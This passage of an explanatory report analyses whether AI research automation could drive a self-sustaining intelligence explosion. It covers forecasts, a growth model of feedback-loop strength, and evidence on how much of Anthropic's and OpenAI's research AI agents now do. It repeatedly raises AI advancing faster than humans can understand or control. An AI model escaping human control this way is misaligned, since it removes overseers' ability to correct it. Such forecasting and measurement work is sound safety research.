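Clark, who is much more optimistic about language models, has said when he would move towards this view. According to the news site ForkLog, he said that if fully automated AI development hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the present paradigm probably has some deficiency that only human invention can overcome. Agents could still help people invent. Ball imagines a laboratory in which 800 people refine the current paradigm and 200 look for new ones. Large numbers of automated junior researchers would let the 200 test their ideas far faster, although the 200 would still have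 to come up with the ideas.

The remaining alternative is a set of slower feedback loops through chips, robots and the wider economy. AI earns revenue, companies spend it on more chips, and those chips run more and better AI. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the algorithmic one. From 1971 to 2011, yearly investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose about a million-fold. AI companies' revenue has also grown four to five times a year, slightly faster than their computing power.

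Robots would extend the loop to physical work. In a model by Epoch AI that 80,000 Hours cites, an economy with general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each grows by 30% a year. Supporters of the slower loops, many of them economists, expect the acceleration to build over five to 20 years, while supporters of the algorithmic loop expect an explosion lasting three to 12 months.

Automated research is the fastest of these routes, and 80,000 Hours calls it the most dramatic and dangerous scenario. That is a good reason to prepare for it, but it doesn't make this route more likely than the slower ones. The routes can also follow one another. If the algorithmic loop stopped after a few years' worth of progress, the chip loop could continue from there.

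### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about this in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They had invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from other participants. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

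Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

The 20 were ranking a danger, which a person can rank highly while thinking it fairly unlikely. The sample also over-represents people who take the subject seriously, since Field and colleagues looked for researchers who had worked on it, and 157 of those they invited did not take part. The interviewers tried to correct for this by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

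Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Sixteen of the 25 interviews, including some with people outside universities, included a technical reason for scepticism about such growth, though only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

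Participants had unflattering explanations for the other side's views. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers tend to join these companies, and that the companies gain from impressing investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot. These explanations may all be true, but none of them shows who is right about the obstacles.

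One company researcher assumed that the METR time horizon would double every four months and need perhaps five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which pointed to spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra's figure of about one work week came in November 2026, some months early. But that figure is from METR's newer suite of tasks, and it doesn't settle the academics' doubts about original ideas.

### The forecasts and what they are forecasts of

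Clark gives a probability of at least 60% that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives 30% for 2027. The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast on 10 November, and Mowshowitz responded in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. Patel (2026) summarised their positions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

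| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
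| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2040, but they refer to quite different events. Clark's system has to be able to build a successor without people. It could do so slowly and with known methods, so it might not be good enough to count as a SAR. A SAR, in turn, might not meet Clark's condition in practice. It only has to be worth more to a company than human researchers who have no AI, and people working alongside it might still improve the results, in which case the company would keep them involved.

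Comparing rows about the same event gives a better idea of the disagreement. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project are fairly close on a SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo and Erdil are further apart on an explosion before 2029, although Patel reports that they don't consider the difference huge. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2040 therefore comes from comparing a system that does AI research with one that does everything.

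Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement among forecasters, because much of it is about how long the gap between the milestones will be. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, within months of a SAR, because he thinks automated researchers would quickly produce the abilities they lack. Someone who doubts the strength of that feedback could accept the same date for a SAR and still expect full automation many years later.

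The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. And they have moved a long way in a year:

- In December 2025, its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. They raised this to about 75% in July.
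- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts only slightly shorter.
- In November, Lifland moved his median for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

The largest cause of the November change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

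They then tried several methods. A straight-line projection of research taste and a projection from Anthropic's figures on automated tasks both gave a SAR by the end of 2027. Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. The old model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Several of these results rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it.

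Mowshowitz thinks the change was in the right direction, but that some people overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. His caution seems right. If one partly redacted report can move a forecast by three years, it is better to treat 2027 as a serious possibility than as the expected date.

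### The odds of this route against the others

None of these forecasters divides the probability of superintelligence among the rival routes. Kokotajlo and Erdil come closest, because they estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion rather than of superintelligence by any route. But each estimate also has a deadline. Erdil's is 20%, and the remaining 80% includes an explosion after 2028, the slower loops and a future without superintelligence.

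Clark's estimates divide the possibilities in a roughly similar way. He leaves up to a 40% chance that automated research won't arrive by the end of 2028, and if it doesn't, he would take that as a sign that people need to invent something new. He hasn't said how likely they would be to succeed, or whether more computing power might be enough.

80,000 Hours reports that AI experts give the intelligence explosion argument a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct. They give only a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than people within two years of AGI, a figure 80,000 Hours considers too low. Most of them evidently expect either a slower explosion than Kokotajlo does or none at all. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that other routes to superintelligence are less likely.

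The claim that automated research is the most likely route therefore rests on informal judgement. A percentage for each route would also be hard to interpret, because laboratories combine the routes. A laboratory might reach superintelligence with a person's idea, experiments run by AI agents and ten times as many chips as before. Forecasters would have to agree on how much of the progress must come from AI for this to count as automated research.

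## How to define the point at which improvement sustains itself

People who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI will at some point contribute enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating by itself. An informal name for that point is "escape velocity", after the speed at which a rocket can switch off its engines and still leave the Earth for good. The phrase seems to have no agreed definition in AI research. Cunningham's survey of terms, which covers 28 publications from Good's 1965 article to work from June 2026, doesn't list it.

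The escape velocity metaphor doesn't supply a definition either. A rocket at escape velocity keeps slowing down because the Earth keeps pulling on it, but it never stops. On a literal reading, AI research would reach escape velocity once a laboratory could go on making progress forever with the same staff and the same chips, however slowly. Human researchers might meet that standard without any help from AI. Forecasters disagree instead about whether progress would keep getting faster.

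*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities "without any growth in exogenous inputs", meaning inputs from outside the feedback loop, such as human labour and training compute. This is the most useful meaning to give "escape velocity", because it concerns the speed of progress and because evidence could show that it hasn't happened.

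Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate, which is the percentage gain per year. If software starts at 1 and triples every year, it reaches 3, then 9, then 27. Each year adds more than the last, but the growth rate stays the same, so this is exponential growth without acceleration. The growth would count as acceleration if the software tripled one year and quadrupled the next, with no extra staff or chips.

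### Autonomy, acceleration and growth without limit

Many descriptions of the threshold combine several conditions. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a closed loop in which models build their successors without human engineers and "the improvements grow with each iteration". *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration". Both definitions specify who does the work and how fast it progresses. "Runaway" can also suggest growth without limit.

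Full autonomy means that AI develops its successors without people, as in Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. That definition contains nothing about speed. Cunningham's survey includes three milestones from Ajeya Cotra that show how much this leaves open:

- Adequacy is the first time machines can "just barely produce output" in a field with no people.
- Parity is the first time that removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people.
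- Supremacy is the first time that removing the people would increase productivity.

A laboratory that dismissed its researchers at adequacy would be fully autonomous but much slower than before. It would have a reason to dismiss them only at supremacy, or if they cost more than they contributed. In a related distinction, Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company could still employ people after that point, for instance because regulation required it or new practices spread slowly.

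Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on who does the work. People could still choose every experiment while AI made the rest of the research so much more productive that progress kept accelerating.

Growth without limit in finite time means that capability passes every finite level before some date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this, although most writers use it for any very fast growth. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already distinguished it from milder cases in 2019. In their Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a certain date.

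### Why full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration

Some analysts expect full autonomy to set off the acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that systems able to do all of AI research would start a runaway loop. There is good reason to expect some change at that point, because agents have to wait for people as long as people do part of the research. Once agents can do every task, a company can use any gain in efficiency to run more of them without leaving more work waiting for a person.

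But improvements may also get harder to find, as the LessWrong essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues. Suppose a team of agents takes a year to build a successor that does research twice as fast. The successor will need 18 months to make the next improvement of the same size if it takes three times as much work, but only nine months if it takes one and a half times as much. Progress slows down in the first case and speeds up in the second, even though no people are involved in either.

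Naam's classification of self-improvement includes this possibility. The classification ranges from productivity gains for human researchers to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. In the three types between these extremes, AI becomes increasingly autonomous but still faces diminishing returns. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but doubts that it will become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

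### Deriving the condition

A simplified version of the model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper can show exactly how fast AI's contribution must grow to outpace the rising difficulty. Their model builds on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 account of innovation.

Let S be the level of software, meaning how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power. One simple measure is the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so S rose 700-fold. Let R be research effort, the total amount of useful research that people and AI agents do together. Staff and chips stay the same throughout. The growth rate of S, written g, is then:

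g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

The other symbols have the following meanings:

- k is a constant that sets the overall speed. It includes the effect of having a certain number of staff and chips.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling R would double the growth rate. It is usually lower, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold increase in S halves the growth rate unless research effort rises too.

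The feedback loop enters through R. Better software makes AI agents more useful, and this raises research effort. If S and R both start at 1, this relation is:

R = S^φ

Here φ (phi) measures how strongly research effort (R) responds to software quality (S). If φ is 0, better software adds nothing to research effort. If φ is 1, doubling S doubles R.

Substituting S^φ for R in the growth equation turns R^λ into S^(φλ). Multiplying this by S^(−β) gives:

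g = k · S^(φλ−β)

If φλ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as software improves. If φλ is smaller than β, growth gets slower, though S never stops rising. If they are equal, growth is constant. The threshold is therefore φλ = β. Dividing one side by the other gives a single number, the loop strength:

loop strength = φλ / β

A loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Loop strength does not depend on the constant k, so a laboratory's present speed cannot be used to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. A laboratory with ten times as many chips as another might progress much faster and still have a loop strength of 0.4.

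### How this relates to the paper

Cunningham and colleagues state their condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The symbols above correspond to theirs as follows.

| Symbol | Elasticity in the paper |
|---|---|
| λ | How new improvements respond to research effort |
| 1 − β | How new improvements respond to the existing level of software |
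| φ | How research effort responds to AI capabilities, multiplied by how capabilities respond to software |

The second row includes a 1 because the paper measures the amount by which software improves each year, while g is a percentage of the existing level. The condition also assumes that β is positive. If β were negative, each improvement would make the next one easier, and growth would accelerate even without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady growth takes more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which implies a positive β.

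Writing φ as a product separates the effect of better software on models' capabilities from the effect of those capabilities on algorithmic progress. Better software might make models much more capable without helping them get much more research done, for example because they have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's researchers consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the mathematical model.

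The paper also shows how to estimate λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. When software grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Historical data can therefore supply this part of the formula, and the paper's tentative estimate puts the loop below the threshold. That estimate and the reasons to doubt it matter less here than the fact that the condition can be estimated at all.

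### An example with invented numbers

Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.5, and the first doubling of software takes one year. These numbers and the values of φ in the table are invented and only illustrate how the formula works.

| φ | Loop strength | Change in growth rate with each doubling of S | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −29% | 23 years | 75 years |
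| 0.3 | 0.42 | −18% | 6 years | 29 years |
| 0.71 | 1 | None | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.4 | +15% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Feedback can be valuable even when it is far too weak to sustain an acceleration. With a loop strength of 0.42, software reaches about 1,000 times its original level in 29 years instead of 75. A laboratory in that position could truthfully say that AI was greatly speeding up its research. But the software's growth rate would still fall by about 18% with every doubling unless the laboratory kept adding people or chips.

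φ = 1 describes the case in which agents do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many agents, so research effort doubles too. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes models of this kind, in which full autonomy leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.7, loop strength would be 0.8 and growth would fall by about 7% with each doubling, even though agents did all the research.

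Progress can also accelerate before AI research becomes autonomous. With the original λ and β, a φ of 0.8 would be enough to give a loop strength of 1.12, even if people still made the most important decisions. Growth would then rise by about 4% per doubling.

One objection is that φ could be greater than 1. In the models that Forethought describes, better software only lets a company run more agents, but in practice it may also make each agent a better researcher. Forethought therefore regards this kind of model as something of a lower bound on what autonomous research could achieve. But a million agents may have to share the chips on which they test their ideas, which would lower φ, possibly to well below 1, and either effect could be the larger one even if research is fully autonomous.

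### From acceleration to growth without limit

In the last row of the table, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The first takes a year, the next about 0.87 years, the next about 0.76, and so on. An infinite number of these periods adds up to 7.7 years, so in this model software would become infinitely good within that time.

The same thing happens for any constant loop strength above 1. In the simple model, then, self-sustaining acceleration and growth without limit in finite time have the same threshold, which is probably why people so often treat them as one event.

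Forethought argues that the two are not equivalent once the model includes the time each cycle of improvement takes. Agents have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Forethought calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions. If each cycle takes at least a week, a laboratory can complete at most 52 or 53 in a year. Each cycle multiplies capability by a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are.

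Infinite growth by a certain date requires an infinite number of cycles before that date, so the generation times must have a finite sum. Generation times of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, but the sum of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on grows without bound, even though each is shorter than the last. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, adding the same amount to capability in every cycle would be enough for infinite growth.

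Forethought considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so its default case is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Such growth could still leave society very little time to react. If a model has a capability score of 10 and each yearly generation squares the previous score, the score would be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

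Few people, if any, expect a real quantity to become infinite. A model that predicts infinity must stop describing reality before then, once something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, becomes important. It may still describe the earlier years well. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore the more useful threshold for anyone deciding when to worry, and Forethought's argument is no reason to think that AI can't reach it.

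### A false alarm

A sudden increase in the growth rate isn't enough to show that AI has crossed the threshold. Suppose again that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, but φ is 0, so better software doesn't raise research effort. The laboratory then gives all its researchers a coding agent that doubles what they get done, and later agents add nothing to that gain.

Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.7, an increase of about 62%. An observer would see a dramatic acceleration, and AI would be the cause. But improvements keep getting harder to find, so by the time S has grown 2.6-fold, the growth rate is back where it was before the coding agent arrived. If software had been tripling every year, this would take about eight months.

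The agent would still be useful after that, because without it growth would have fallen by 38% over the same 2.6-fold improvement. But it would have given the laboratory a temporary boost rather than self-sustaining improvement.

A real crossing could look much less impressive at first. With a loop strength of 1.4, doubling software raises the growth rate by only 15%, and software would have to improve about elevenfold to raise it by the same 62%. An observer who looked only for large jumps would notice the false alarm but miss the real crossing in its early stages.

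METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, which Salvaggio also reports, is compatible with both a one-off increase and a loop strength above 1. Even strong evidence that AI caused the increase wouldn't distinguish between them, because AI would be the cause in either case.

### Loops that weaken, and loops that are too narrow

The simple model treats λ, β and φ as constants, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change. A loop strength above 1 today may later fall below 1, making the acceleration a temporary "growth spurt", as they call it. The rocket metaphor fails here too, because research can reach the threshold and then drop back below it.

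A spurt can occur when AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total by 45%. Even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only half, because the other process would still use as much as before. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

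Gains can also stop because there is little room left to improve. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double its efficiency. A laboratory might therefore see a burst of gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and mistake it for self-sustaining improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research. AI's progress in programming and mathematics could therefore accelerate for years while its progress on messier work remained much slower. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. A claim to have reached escape velocity should name the capability that is accelerating.

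The definition should also specify which inputs count as external. The simple model holds the number of chips constant, so it omits the economic loop through revenue and chips. If that loop is included, its contribution counts towards the threshold of 1. For example, a software loop of 0.8 and an economic loop of 0.3 (both invented numbers) would add up to 1.1, so the company's progress would accelerate even though its software loop alone couldn't sustain this. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, so a software loop that passed 1 by itself would leave much less time to respond.

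Loops within the software can also combine. Better training methods produce more capable agents, better methods of running models let a company use more agents on the same chips, and each kind of progress can help with the other. The paper shows that together they can pass the threshold even when the main loop, through more capable models, falls short on its own. Measuring only that loop could therefore give a false sense of safety.

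### What an observer would see

The key test of self-sustaining acceleration is whether the growth rate keeps rising without increases in staff or computing power. The test should measure percentage growth rather than the size of each new improvement, and it should cover several doublings of software because a single rise could be a false alarm.

Frontier laboratories rarely provide such a clean test, because they are always hiring people and adding chips. An observer therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without those additions. For example, if a laboratory doubled its computing power and its growth rate rose by a third, the new chips might explain the whole increase. Alternatively, an observer can estimate the parts of the loop separately and watch whether their product approaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this arguably the most important empirical exercise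 for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur.

People outside the laboratories are unlikely to recognize this point through casual observation. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, compares the public to a bystander who watches one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the drivers, but the bystander may only notice that both are extremely fast. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so they might not notice if it began to improve much faster.

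The table shows what each threshold predicts. Some of the evidence, such as who makes decisions in a laboratory, is relevant only to autonomy and can't show whether progress sustains itself.

| Threshold | What an observer would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | AI develops one or more successors, from choosing ideas to judging results, and people do none of the research. Progress may be fast or slow. | People still choose the experiments, rescue failed work or decide which results to trust. Research stops when they step back. |
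| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate keeps rising over several doublings of software while staff and computing power stay the same, or after the observer has subtracted the effect of their growth. People may still take part. | The growth rate jumps once and then falls back. It rises only when the laboratory adds people or chips, or by no more than those additions would explain. |
| Growth without limit in finite time | Capability keeps rising with no sign of a ceiling, and each generation of AI takes less time than the last. The times shrink so quickly that their sum approaches a fixed date. | Generation times level off, for instance because a training run can't get any shorter. Capability approaches a ceiling. |

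## How to measure the share of work done by AI and the time it saves

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much more research gets done each time AI improves. Research can't be counted directly, so laboratories count what is easy to record, such as lines of code, hours of agent activity and finished tasks. They also ask staff how much faster AI makes their work. The counts are fairly reliable, but they can rise a lot without research speeding up. Staff estimates are a more direct measure of the speedup, though much less reliable.

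### Code, running time and spending

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Anthropic notes that its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. The rest of the merged code includes code generated by other software, as well as code written by people.

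The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the time it saves. Suppose an engineer writes 20 lines a day by hand, and an agent adds 80 lines of tests that she would not have written otherwise. The agent wrote 80% of the code but saved her no time.

Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they used to. The report gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, but output per engineer was flat until 2025, so any earlier year gives about the same ratio. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

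Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. METR (2026) also cautions that accounts of AI's contributions are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

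OpenAI counts how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day. The total includes agents that other agents start, and many agents run at once. It also includes unproductive time, so an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds three-quarters of a workday.

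The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was consuming more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates this at the prices it charges outside customers, which may be well above its own costs. It also uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Anthropic has published a similar measure of activity. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

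The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress. In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with growing use of agents, but the company also had far more computing power, which lets people run more experiments even without agents.

Some better evidence of saved time comes from OpenAI's internal help desk. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that receives those requests instead. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The people who provided this help now have more time for other work, although OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

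### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures delegation on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no help from AI) to 5 (full autonomy), labeled AL0 to AL5. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3 itself. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

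Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Even an unbiased rater would depend on what people write down. If someone fixes an agent's mistake without mentioning it, the task may look more autonomous than it was.

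The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over it.

New work can also raise AI's share. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month, all led by people, and agents then become cheap enough to lead another 35 that the team used to skip. If every task counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, even though people still do everything they did before. The extra work may be useful, but the index would be a poor measure of how much human work AI had taken over.

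The kind of work people delegate also matters. OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of task and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This fits the view that people still choose the direction. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and this understates planning because a decision about what to try next may take one sentence while the code to try it takes thousands of lines.

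### Whether the delegated tasks succeed

Delegating a task saves time only if the result is usable. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

An intervention can range from a one-line reminder to hours of troubleshooting. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a task that would take her eight hours. She saves more than seven hours if she then spends 20 minutes correcting the agent, but less than two if she spends six hours finding out why its results make no sense. OpenAI publishes how often people intervened but not how long they spent, so nobody outside the company can use its success rates to calculate the time saved.

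OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. This is reasonable, but it probably removes a lot of the work most like research, where nobody knows right away whether a result is correct.

Anthropic uses a stricter standard, counting a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A separate Claude judges this. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move these rates in the short term. The success rate rises as people learn which tasks agents handle well, but falls as they assign harder tasks to improved models. To find out what agents can do without help, researchers have to give different models the same tasks and not intervene.

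### What staff say about their own speed

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. It asked them to compare their output when using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

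The last part of the question matters because it excludes tools and clean-up jobs that people take on only because AI makes them easy. But respondents also had to imagine a way of working that some of them had abandoned. One employee told Anthropic that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

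By October, Anthropic staff were reporting a speedup of about 12 times from AI, according to informal Slack polls that METR saw during its investigation of the company. The Indian Express describes this figure as the average among people who used the company's most capable internal model, and says it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae describes it as a maximum. Neither gives the number of respondents or the exact wording of the question.

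These polls are not evidence that uplift tripled between March and October. The March result is a median from 130 people, while the October one may be a mean, which a few very large answers can raise considerably. In a post on LessWrong, wunan quotes a discussion of an earlier Anthropic system card, in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of two but a mean above three. The October question also covered only people using the best internal model, who may have been the keenest users.

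METR considered the October polls very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who finishes her part 12 times as fast may then wait for a colleague, an available chip or a decision. METR also had internal surveys by team and about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as finding the reports of "dramatic uplift" consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress but "challenging to interpret".

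Insiders with access to all the data are also uncertain. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in response to METR that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Trials that compare work with and without AI

A randomised trial doesn't depend on people's ability to judge their own speed. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes one that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

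Before they started, the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer when they could use it.

Those models are long out of date, and so is the slowdown, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed may still matter. They thought they were about 1.2 times as fast when they were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated by the same factor in March, their true uplift would have been just under threefold instead of fourfold, so an error of that size would not explain away the gain. Their error could be smaller, because they have much more practice with agents, or larger, because they work for a company that sells them.

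METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, of whom ten had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

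The point estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both new intervals include no effect. METR also thinks the trial probably missed much of the benefit, because people who expected the most from AI avoided the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

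Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. METR believes AI was speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

METR is considering several changes to the design. People might be more willing to give up AI if the experiments were shorter and better paid. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, so that developers can't hold any back. Another option is to assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole experiment, but METR expects this to make it even harder to recruit AI enthusiasts.

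Forecasters have had to use judgement to combine this evidence. AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the coding uplift at about 2 later in 2026. He treated the smaller result from METR's second trial, equivalent to an uplift of 1.04, as something like a lower bound, and weighed it against evidence such as Anthropic's survey.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

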